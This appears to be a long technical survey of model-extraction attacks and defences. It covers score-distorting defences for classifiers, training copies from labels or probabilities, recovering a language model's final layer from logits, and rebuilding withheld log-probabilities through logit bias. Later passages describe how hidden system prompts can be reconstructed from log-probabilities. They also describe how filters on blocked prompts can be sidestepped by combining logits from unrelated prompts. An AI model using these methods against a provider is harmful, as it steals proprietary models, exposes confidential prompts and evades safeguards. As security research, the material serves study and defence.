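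The formula would be less effective for logistic regression. An extractor who knows β and γ can start at the decision boundary, where the true score is 0.5, and move away gradually. Along that path, the extractor can tell which of the two possible scores is correct.

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on neural networks, with 19,200 queries per copy. The copy's agreement with the target fell from 93% to 68% on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 84% to 60% on film reviews. The target's accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, however, the protected model agreed with the original only 85% of the time, so the defence changed some labels.

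It also made the scores nearly useless as probabilities. On the digits, it changed each class's score by an average of 0.17, or 1.7 over all ten classes, when the largest possible total is 2. Random noise that preserved the order of the classes was an unreliable defence. It cut agreement to 46% on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on photographs of clothing.

In other defences, the provider changes the scores to alter the direction in which a copy's weights move during training. Training on one answer moves the weights by Σᵢ yᵢgᵢ, where yᵢ is the returned score for class i and gᵢ is the direction in which the weights would move if class i were certain.

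In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) choose scores that turn the copy's training update as far as possible from the direction the original scores would give, while limiting the total change to the scores. They don't know the copy's weights, so they calculate the directions with a substitute network. Against copies trained with 50,000 queries, they report that the defence reduced accuracy by 30% to 53% on MNIST and by 13% to 28% on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The target lost 1% to 2% of its accuracy. A variant of the method never changes which class scores highest.

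Adaptive misinformation mainly distorts the answers to suspicious queries. A detector looks for inputs unlike the target's training data, and the API mixes the target's answers to those inputs with the output of a second network trained to be wrong. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) distinguishes defences that preserve every label from those that give up some accuracy for more protection, and places prediction poisoning in the second group. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), adaptive misinformation at three increasing strengths lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%.

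*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) introduces gradient redirection, which pushes the copy's weights in a direction that the provider chooses. The provider calculates how far each class's gᵢ points in that direction, then moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the one with the highest. If the provider allows a total change of 0.2 for the fox photograph, and fox has the lowest value and cat the highest, the scores change from (0.800, 0.178, 0.022) to (0.700, 0.178, 0.122). This is the best possible choice within the limit, and calculating it takes about as much computation as three extra runs of the substitute network, whereas prediction poisoning needs a separate calculation for every class.

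Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences at equal cost to users. The table gives the copy's error rate when the extractor's inputs resemble the target's training data:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, target loses 1 point of accuracy | CIFAR-10, scores change by 0.5 | CIFAR-100, scores change by 0.5 | CUB200, scores change by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Random noise | 9.8% | 9.3% | 38.5% | 50.7% |
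| Reverse sigmoid | not comparable | 9.3% | 38.0% | 45.9% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 12.1% | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6% | 9.5% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4% | 15.5% | 44.1% | 55.6% |

A change of 0.5 means the defence moved, on average, a quarter of the total probability to other classes. That is a large distortion for anyone who relies on the scores, yet the best defence on CIFAR-10 reduced the copy's accuracy only from 91.0% to 84.5%. The reverse sigmoid has no figure in the first column because it reaches that accuracy loss only after changing the scores by more than 1. The setup also favoured gradient redirection, because Mazeika and colleagues trained the substitute network on the extractor's own queries and assumed all of them were available in advance.

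### Discarding the scores

A defence that preserves every label can't make extraction harder than a label-only API would, because the extractor can ignore the scores. Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where a copy trained only on the protected model's labels reached 78% agreement, compared with 22% for the best of three attempts to work around the distortion. The label-only copy needed 19,200 queries, against 4,800 for the same agreement with undistorted scores. The difference was much larger on MNIST, where copies reached 97% agreement using 300 images with scores, but only 96% using 19,200 images with only labels.

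When Orekondy and colleagues gave the extractor 50,000 queries, removing the scores lowered the copy's accuracy by only 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but by up to 23.4% on CUB200, which has 200 similar classes. Distorting the scores while preserving the labels can therefore protect a model with many classes, but it does little to stop an extractor with many queries from copying a simple one.

The same objection applies to *Model-Guardian* (2025), which flattens the scores but keeps the relationships between classes. It reduced the accuracy of copies by 19% to 35% in six attacks that used synthetic inputs. The paper argues that normal users are unaffected because they need only the top class or the order of the classes. If that is true, the provider could return the order alone. The defence harms any users who do need the probabilities.

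Defences that change some labels can hinder label-only extraction too, but they also give honest users wrong answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained copies on only the top classes from models protected by gradient redirection. In most settings, these copies did worse than copies trained on the distorted scores. They did better only when the distortion was strong.

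## Training a copy of a classifier from labels, top-k scores or full probabilities

Most extractors who want a copy of a large image classifier send it images, collect the answers and train their own network on the pairs, rather than trying to recover its weights. This works on almost any classifier because the extractor doesn't need exact outputs or any knowledge of the target's layers, but the copy only approximates the target. When the API doesn't return scores, the copy's accuracy falls by between almost nothing and more than 20 percentage points, depending mainly on which images the extractor can send and how many.

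### The loss for labels and for probabilities

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the copy's answer is from the target's. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If the target gives class k a probability pₖ and the copy gives it qₖ, the loss on one input is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln(qₖ)

With a hard label y, the extractor sets the probability of y to 1 and all the others to 0, which leaves

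H = −ln(q_y)

For the fox photograph, the target's probabilities are 0.800 for fox, 0.178 for dog and 0.022 for cat. A half-trained copy might give 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, which matches the target on fox but ranks cat above dog. With the label alone, the copy's loss is −ln(0.80), or 0.223. With all three probabilities, the loss is 0.754, and it reaches its minimum of 0.570 when the copy's probabilities equal the target's.

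Gradient descent changes each of the copy's logits in proportion to pₖ − qₖ:

| Answer used for training | Fox | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | +0.200 | −0.050 | −0.150 |
| All probabilities | 0.000 | +0.128 | −0.128 |

Training on the probabilities corrects the copy's mistake directly. Training on the label instead lowers the logit for dog, which is already too low, and keeps raising the logit for fox until its probability approaches 1, well above the target's 0.8.

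### What the probabilities add

Full probabilities give information about similarities between classes. For a photograph of a fox, they can show that the fox looks more like a dog than a cat. An extractor that receives just labels can learn this only by finding similar photographs that the target labels "dog". A label leaves out more when there are more classes. For a classifier of 200 bird species, each set of full probabilities compares the top species with 199 others.

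Probabilities also make the training signal less variable. Suppose the extractor has photographs that could show either a fox or a dog, and the target's probabilities for fox are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Their variance is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033. The target labels half the photographs "fox" and half "dog", so the labels, counted as ones and zeros, have a variance of 0.25, which is 75 times as large. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the extractor needs 75 times as many labels as probabilities to estimate the average signal from such photographs equally well.

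Hinton and colleagues gave both reasons in 2015, when they introduced distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Menon and colleagues developed the variance argument in 2021 for labels that are themselves random. If ℓ is the loss on a random example and x is its input, then

Var(ℓ) = Var(E[ℓ | x]) + E[Var(ℓ | x)]

The second term comes from the randomness of the label. If 80% of photographs that look like this one show foxes, their labels (1 for "fox", 0 otherwise) have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Training on the true probabilities removes this term.

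An API that returns only hard labels gives the label "fox" to every photograph for which "fox" is the most probable class, so the labels are consistent but overstate the probability. The extra variance of hard labels comes from similar inputs that get different labels because they fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

### Confident answers and top-k scores

Both benefits shrink when the target is confident. If it assigns probabilities of 0.999, 0.0008 and 0.0002 to three classes, none differs from the hard label by more than 0.001, so training on the probabilities is almost the same as training on the label.

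The extractor can enlarge the small probabilities by raising every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. With T = 4, the confident answer becomes 0.777, 0.131 and 0.092. Jagielski and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5. The method depends on the small digits, however. Rounding the original answer to three decimals gives 0.999, 0.001 and 0.000, which loses the ratio between the last two classes.

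When the API returns only the top k scores, the extractor has to estimate the other scores, and a simple way is to divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. If the top five of 1,000 classes have a total probability of 0.97, each of the other 995 gets about 0.00003. The extractor can misplace at most 0.03 of the probability, so returning only five scores should do little harm to the copy.

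Jagielski and colleagues compared copies trained on all of a classifier's probabilities with copies trained on only the top five. The classifier had 193 million parameters and had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. With 130,000 queries, the larger of their two copy networks reached a top-5 accuracy of 84.8% from all the probabilities and 85.0% from the top five. With 1.3 million queries, the figures were 94.3% and 94.2%. Across all their comparisons, using only the top five changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points and fidelity by about 0.6, and neither option was consistently better.

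Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the copy's first five, so it is unlikely to reveal losses further down the list. Even so, a provider probably gains little protection by cutting 1,000 scores to five.

Adding unlabeled images made a much larger difference. Jagielski and colleagues also used MixMatch, a training method that guesses labels for images the extractor never sends to the target. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a copy with 88.0% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 53.4% with 250 queries and 86.5% with 4,000.

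### Images of the wrong kind

That method requires images like the target's training data, which many extractors don't have. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) considered an extractor who doesn't know the training data, the network's internals or even what the classes mean. The extractor sends the target random images from a large public collection and trains a copy on its outputs. *Knockoff Nets* points out that a bird classifier may then receive many dog photographs, and proposes truncating or rounding the scores as a countermeasure. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examines the attack, notes that it assumes the API returns every probability.

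A hard label is a poor training target for an image that fits none of the classes. If a bird classifier labels a photo of a dog "sparrow", the copy learns to give sparrow a probability near 1 for that image. Full probabilities, such as 0.3 for sparrow and smaller amounts for twenty other species, teach the copy that the image is ambiguous and which species share some of its features.

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, measured how much the choice of query images matters. Their target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, and the extractor could send 50,000 images, the size of the classifier's training set. When 1% of the queries were real training images and the rest random noise, the copy reached 26.4% from labels and 47.2% from probabilities. Replacing the noise with photographs of house numbers raised both figures and reduced the gap to seven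 percentage points. With 10% training images and 90% noise, the gap was just over one point.

An attacker can still train a fairly good copy from labels alone, even with unsuitable photographs, if the classes are few and distinct. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used only labels and 30,000 ImageNet photographs. When the photographs were chosen at random, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with the target's 92.2%. A copy of a classifier for 200 bird species reached only 33.8%, compared with its target's 77.1%.

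Jindal and colleagues then trained five copies at once and queried the photographs on which the copies disagreed or were least certain. The best versions of this method reached 83.1% on CIFAR-10 and 45.9% on the birds. Choosing photographs this way made up for some of the missing detail, but the bird copy was more than 30 points behind its target. The tests of prediction poisoning showed a similar contrast between these two data sets.

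### Generating the images

In data-free extraction, an extractor with no images trains a generator network alongside the copy to produce them. The generator learns to produce inputs on which the outputs of the copy and target differ, while the copy learns to match the target on those inputs. *D-ADD* (2025) also describes generators that instead maximise the confidence of the prediction.

To improve the generator, the extractor has to know how a small change to an input would affect the disagreement between the target and the copy. That depends on the target's gradients, which the API doesn't return. A method called MAZE estimates them by comparing the target's outputs for slightly different inputs. With labels alone, most small changes to an input don't change the output, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Label-only versions need another source of gradients, such as the copy.

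Data-free methods used to need very many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MAZE and a similar method, DFME, require millions, while thousands are enough for Knockoff Nets. Shafran and colleagues allowed DFME 20 million queries for CIFAR-10.

Publicly available image generators have since changed this. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make 200,000 images for each data set from text prompts such as "a photo of a church". Because each prompt names the class, they could train the copy on these images before querying the target. They then sent some of the images to the target and trained the copy further on its answers.

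On CIFAR-10, the target had 93.9% accuracy, and the copy had 80.6% before any queries. Training on 5,000 queries raised the copy's accuracy to 81.5% with labels and 88.8% with probabilities. With labels, 200,000 queries raised it only to 87.9%.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the paper's text also gives an accuracy of 87% for 5,000 label queries. If that figure is right, accuracy was only about two points higher with probabilities than with labels. Some of the other gaps look too large for the number of queries. On one subset of ImageNet, switching from labels to probabilities raised accuracy by 18 points with only 50 queries, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways too.

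Shi and colleagues gave five older data-free methods the same budget of 5,000 queries. The copies reached 10.5% to 12.6% accuracy with labels and 10.7% to 13.4% with probabilities, when guessing gives 10%. These results are weak evidence of how output detail affects those methods, since neither labels nor probabilities help a generator that has barely started to learn.

The new method needs no photographs from the extractor, but Stable Diffusion was trained on real ones. The extractor also has to know the class names, which was not necessary in *Knockoff Nets*.

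### The measured gaps

The table compares copies trained with the same number of queries but different types of answer. The figures are accuracies (top-5 for ImageNet). The restricted answer is a hard label, except in the last two rows, where it is the top five scores.

| Source | Target's data (target's accuracy) | Images sent | Queries | Restricted answer | All probabilities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
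| Shafran and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (95.5%) | 1% training images, 99% noise | 50,000 | 26.4% | 47.2% | 20.8 |
| Shafran and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (95.5%) | 1% training images, 99% house numbers | 50,000 | 68.1% | 75.3% | 7.2 |
| Shafran and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (95.5%) | 10% training images, 90% noise | 50,000 | 81.3% | 82.6% | 1.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (93.9%) | Generated | 5,000 | 81.5% | 88.8% | 7.3 |
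| Shi and colleagues | ImageNette (92.3%) | Generated | 1,000 | 70.0% | 83.9% | 13.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageFruit (78.5%) | Generated | 130 | 62.4% | 70.8% | 8.4 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageYellow (90.8%) | Generated | 50 | 64.1% | 82.4% | 18.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | ImageSquawk (92.5%) | Generated | 30 | 73.6% | 83.6% | 10.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (79.9%) | Generated | 150,000 | 60.5% | 72.3% | 11.8 |
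| Shi and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet (64.6%) | Generated | 200,000 | 46.0% | 58.5% | 12.5 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | ImageNet (97.2%) | ImageNet photographs | 130,000 | 85.0% | 84.8% | −0.2 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | ImageNet (97.2%) | ImageNet photographs | 1.3 million | 94.2% | 94.3% | 0.1 |

(ImageNette, ImageFruit, ImageYellow and ImageSquawk are small subsets of ImageNet.)

The first three rows, from 2023, give the clearest evidence about the effect of access to suitable images, because the gap falls from 21 points to about one while the target and the number of queries stay the same. The ImageNet rows date from 2019. In the 2025 results, an extractor without photographs needs only a few thousand queries to produce a copy that used to take millions. The probabilities still make a clear difference in those results, which suggests that generated images are not yet a full substitute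 for real ones.

More queries reduce the gap slowly, as Lee and colleagues found on handwritten digits. With generated images and 100 or 200 classes, a gap of about 12 points remained after 150,000 or 200,000 queries.

A trained copy will disagree with its target on some inputs, whatever the API returns. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier with the target's own starting weights and order of training examples. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images, because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order. With different starting weights and a different order of examples, agreement was 93.4%. On random inputs, agreement was about 60%. A trained copy can be as accurate as its target, but an extractor who needs near-perfect agreement has to recover the target's weights.

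### The target as a labelling service

In their main experiment, Shafran and colleagues gave the extractor only real training images. They trained one copy on the target's probabilities, another on its labels and a third on the true labels, which don't come from the target. All three reached nearly the same accuracy and learned at about the same speed. The result was the same for CIFAR-10 and for MNLI, which involves classifying pairs of sentences. Probabilities helped somewhat when the extractor had only 5% of the training data, but this benefit disappeared as the share grew.

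Shafran and colleagues conclude that an extractor with suitable data uses the target model mainly to label that data. The copy learns the task from the images, and human labellers could have supplied the labels instead.

The choice of images probably makes the effect look stronger than usual. A network tends to label nearly all its own training images correctly and with high confidence, so its probabilities, its labels and the true labels are almost identical. The probabilities could help more on new images of the same kind. In the ImageNet experiment, where the target was trained on a billion other photographs, copies trained on its probabilities were 0.5 to 1.3 points more accurate than copies trained on the true labels.

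If the target is a labelling service, the extractor can compare the target's price with other services' prices. Shafran and colleagues put the cost of labelling the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at $2,000 to $2,400. An extraction with 20 million queries would cost less than that only if each query cost under $0.00012. Image classification services charged roughly $1 to $10 per thousand queries in 2018, according to Lee and colleagues. At those prices, 20 million queries would cost at least $20,000, but the 5,000 queries in the diffusion experiment would cost between $5 and $50.

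Shafran and colleagues argued that an extractor generally can't reduce both the number of images and the number of queries it needs. The diffusion experiment reduced both, though much of the copy's accuracy came from the image generator rather than the target. If the 81.5% figure is correct, hiding the scores in the CIFAR-10 run removed most of what the extractor gained by querying.

Hiding scores therefore hinders extractors most when they have few suitable images, a small budget or a target with many similar classes. It does little to stop someone who has many suitable images and lacks only the labels. Medical scans are a likely example, because expert labels for them are expensive. An API that returns only the diagnosis still provides a label for the price of a query.

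## What full logits reveal about a language model's last layer

The last step of a language model is linear, so an extractor who sees all the model's logits for a few thousand prompts can calculate the weights used in that step, apart from multiplication by one unknown matrix. By contrast, a copy trained on a target's answers is only approximate, and the methods that recover a small ReLU network's weights exactly don't work on language models.

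### Thousands of logits from a shorter vector

A language model turns the text it has received into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The length h is the hidden dimension. The model then multiplies g by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W·g

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension h. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192. For any prompt, the list of logits is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so all the lists lie in an h-dimensional subspace.

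Take a model with five tokens and h = 2:

| Token | Weights in W | Logits for prompt A, g = (1, 2) | Logits for prompt B, g = (3, 1) | Logits for prompt C, g = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The extractor sees the logits but not the weights or hidden vectors. Doubling the logits for A and adding those for B gives exactly the logits for C. The extractor can find the multipliers, 2 and 1, from the logits of the first two tokens and then predict the other three logits for C. In LLaMA 65B, 8,192 logits determine the other 23,808 in the same way, once the extractor has enough complete lists of logits.

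Log-probabilities work too, although they give the logits only up to a constant shift. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) explain in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that subtracting the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary cancels this shift. This leaves the logits shifted to average zero, and the shifted logits for C are still twice those for A plus those for B. Commercial APIs rarely return even the full log-probabilities, but extractors have found ways to rebuild them.

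### From logits to weights

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this structure into an extraction method:

1. Send slightly more than h random prompts and put the logits in a matrix Q, with one column per prompt. If h is unknown, keep adding prompts until step 3 works.
2. Calculate the singular value decomposition Q = U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly the logits extend in each direction.
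3. Count the singular values before they drop almost to zero. This count is h.
4. Keep the first h columns of U and multiply each by its singular value. The result is W·G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.

Step 4 works because Q = W·H, where H contains the hidden vectors. Multiplying both sides by V gives U·Σ = W·(H·V), so G is H·V.

In the five-token example, the singular values are 15.1, 4.0 and 0, so h is 2. In practice, rounding would keep the last value from being exactly zero. If the last logit for C were 0.1 instead of 0, the third singular value would be about 0.03. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, which here is still between the second and third.

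With fewer than h prompts, there is no drop in the singular values, because each new list of logits adds a new direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of significant singular values rose with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. To find h alone, the extractor needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

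### Why an unknown matrix remains

If the first column of W in the example were twice as large and the first entry of every hidden vector half as large, the logits would be the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix S, W·S⁻¹ and S·g give the same logits as W and g.

The earlier layers don't determine which version is right. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the hidden vector is a sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Multiplying each layer's output weights by S, and cancelling S wherever a later layer reads the result, gives a model with different weights but identical outputs, so no number of queries can distinguish it from the original.

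This argument needs a correction for real transformers, because almost all of them normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last step. Halving one entry would change that length, but rotating the vector wouldn't, so the outputs determine W up to a rotation or reflection. This leaves about h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h².

For LLaMA 65B, W has 262 million weights, about 0.4% of the model. Not knowing G leaves 67 million numbers undetermined. Recovering W up to a rotation would reduce that to about 34 million. Carlini and colleagues describe a method for doing this and demonstrate it on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, but its computing time grows with h⁶, which makes it impractical for large models.

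The singular values can also reveal which of two common types of normalisation a model uses, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry before rescaling, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a constant vector that restores it. If the extractor subtracts the average list of logits from every list, the constant vector cancels and the count of singular values falls to h − 1. With RMSNorm, it stays at h. Carlini and colleagues used this difference to tell the two types apart in open models and to identify LayerNorm in OpenAI's ada and babbage.

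G disappears if the extractor knows the hidden vectors. In 2021, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted the private last layer of models whose other layers were a public pretrained network. The extractor can run the public layers to calculate the hidden vector g for any text, so each logit gives a linear equation in the weights, as in logistic regression. Carlini and colleagues describe their method as quite similar, but theirs doesn't require knowledge of the earlier layers.

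### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models with known weights. To measure the error in W, they used the real weights to choose the best possible G:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Recovered value | Typical error in a weight (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
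| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, the weights of a randomly initialised model differ from the real ones by about 2 × 10⁻². That is 250 to 670 times the error for the Pythia and LLaMA models, but only 33 to 50 times the error for the two GPT-2 models.

The method was clearly wrong about the hidden dimension of only one model, GPT-2 Small, finding 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues checked 10,000 of the model's hidden vectors and found that they also spanned only 757 dimensions at the model's default precision. At 64-bit precision, the vectors spanned all 768, but about a dozen dimensions were much weaker than the rest. The method had therefore correctly measured how many dimensions the model effectively used.

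### Noise and low precision

Rounding error can hide weak directions, as in GPT-2 Small, but storing the weights at lower precision does little to prevent extraction. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same hidden dimension from LLaMA 7B with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Rounding the entries of W changes the subspace that contains the logits, but W still has only h columns, so that subspace still has at most h dimensions.

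Noise added to the logits is more effective because it has components in every direction, including those that W can't produce. If each logit gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise produces singular values of up to about σ(√n + √l), where n is the number of prompts and l is the size of the vocabulary. With σ = 0.01, 1,000 prompts and 50,000 tokens, this limit is about 2.6. Real directions with much smaller singular values can't be distinguished from the noise.

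The extractor can respond by sending more prompts. Four times as many prompts would roughly double the real singular values but raise the limit for the noise only from 2.6 to 2.9. As with noisy classifier scores, this works even if the API always adds the same noise to the same prompt.

Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of repeatable noise by adding it to logits from GPT-2, ada and babbage, then extracting W again at different noise levels. They measured the error in the extracted weights against the real weights for GPT-2, and against their own noise-free extraction for ada and babbage. They note that more noise makes extraction harder and the outputs less useful, but they measured only the error in the weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether any noise level would stop an extractor and still be acceptable to users.

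A provider can also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's W, at right angles to the real ones, and put random noise in the matching entries of the hidden vector. The extra columns were small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions, but they made its hidden dimension appear to be 1,024.

Faulty data can inflate the count in the same way. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and 504 corrupted outputs would make 4,096 look like 4,600. The guess is plausible but weak, since two of the four LLaMA models have hidden dimensions that aren't powers of two (5,120 and 6,656). OpenAI confirmed the value that Carlini and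 colleagues recovered but asked them not to publish it.

The hidden dimension is a rough guide to a model's size. According to Finlayson and colleagues, most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

### Outputs as a signature

The subspace also identifies the model that produced an output. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of Pythia 70M, copies of the model saved during training. An output from one checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Users can use this to check whether a provider has changed a model. A new subspace means W has changed. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained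 only the earlier layers.

This signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has extracted the subspace can make up outputs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test. Normalised hidden vectors lie on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, so real outputs lie on the ellipsoid as well as in the subspace. In an experiment with four open models, the model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

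Extracting the ellipsoid takes far more data than extracting the subspace. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown numbers. That is 5 for the five-token example and about 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B, whose subspace can be extracted from about 4,096 outputs. Doubling h multiplies the computing time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million parameters and h = 64. They roughly extrapolate that doing the same for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors. Recovering the ellipsoid would improve only the estimate of the last layer, by reducing G to a rotation.

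Even if an API withheld all numbers and returned only a complete ranking of tokens by probability, the ranking would reveal something about W. With five tokens and h = 2, a typical W can produce only 20 of the 120 possible rankings. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's logit with its rank and applied the same singular value decomposition. On Pythia 70M, this gave the hidden dimension and an approximate last layer. The method assumes that every token's logit varies by about the same amount, which held well, and that hidden vectors roughly follow a normal distribution, which held only loosely.

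The approximation is too coarse to forge the signature. Finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.00012, the updated model could produce none of the tested full rankings.

Shorter rankings can identify a model without exposing its last layer. For Pythia 70M, which has 50,304 tokens and h = 512, the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a closely related model in half the tests. The extracted W was a less accurate estimate of Pythia's W than the related model's own W until the rankings contained about 16,000 tokens. Finlayson and colleagues suggest h tokens as a conservative limit on ranking length. An API that lists five tokens is far below that limit, but if it lets users ban tokens, they can recover the full ranking by repeatedly banning the top one.

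### Beyond the last layer

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer. For any prompt, an extractor who knows W·G can calculate G⁻¹·g, which is the hidden vector g in different coordinates. But the layers that produce g are non-linear, and their inputs are tokens that the extractor can't adjust in small steps.

Theoretical work has instead studied how to copy a model's behaviour over whole sequences without recovering its weights. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, gave an efficient algorithm for models whose probabilities form a low-rank matrix, provided the extractor can choose the start of a sequence and query how it continues. These include hidden Markov models, which generate each token from a hidden state that changes at random and are too simple to produce meaningful language.

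In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a related structure in the logits of real language models. They built a matrix in which each row holds the next-token logits for one opening text followed by each of many possible continuations. W limits the logits for each continuation to at most h dimensions, so 1,000 continuations could together need up to 1,000 × h. The measured matrices were close to ones with far fewer dimensions. This structure was absent at the start of training but emerged early.

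A row can therefore be approximated by a combination of other rows, just as the logits for prompt C are a combination of those for A and B. Golowich and colleagues expressed one prompt as a combination of unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then generated a coherent continuation by querying the model only on those prompts and combining the resulting logits. This could get around filters that block certain prompts.

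A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an extractor can learn such a model in polynomial time by choosing token sequences and receiving the full log-probabilities for the next token. Sampled text alone isn't enough in general, because even a model whose matrix has rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve that problem from random samples.

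The proof doesn't yet cover real language models. It requires the approximation error to fall as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is a large constant. In OLMo2-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, the error fell only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take roughly 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 copy of TinyStories-8M, a small model of children's stories, and the copy wrote readable but clumsy sentences. Because the copy generates text by itself, this goes beyond extracting the last layer, but it is far from extracting a production model.

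### Recovering hidden prompts

Log-probabilities can also leak text that the provider adds to a user's prompt, such as a confidential system message, though this doesn't reveal the model's weights. Every token's probability depends on all the preceding text, so the full list contains clues about words the user never sees. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities, and it recovered 27% of them exactly. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Finlayson (2025) used the low-dimensional subspace to compress the log-probabilities from several steps without losing information. This made exact recovery 2 to 3.5 times as frequent, raising it from 17% to 60% on one test set. Prompts can still be recovered if the provider withholds log-probabilities.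 *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a method that uses the generated text instead, but it requires access to the model's weights.

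## Rebuilding log-probabilities that a language-model API withholds

Extracting a language model's last layer requires complete lists of logits, but in early 2024 commercial APIs typically showed log-probabilities for only a few top tokens. Many of these APIs also accepted a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Users normally set it to make a word more likely or to ban it. OpenAI's API accepted biases from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens at once. A large bias can move almost any token into the visible list, so a user who sends enough queries can learn the log-probability of every token.

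### Lifting hidden tokens into the top five

Let R be the most likely token, with logit z_R, and let i be a hidden token with logit zᵢ. The extractor adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the list, and leaves R alone. The API then returns these log-probabilities:

y_R = z_R − ln S

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − ln S

Here S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, including the biased one. Subtracting one line from the other cancels it:

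z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

(The paper by Carlini and colleagues prints B with a minus sign here, which doesn't follow from the definitions.)

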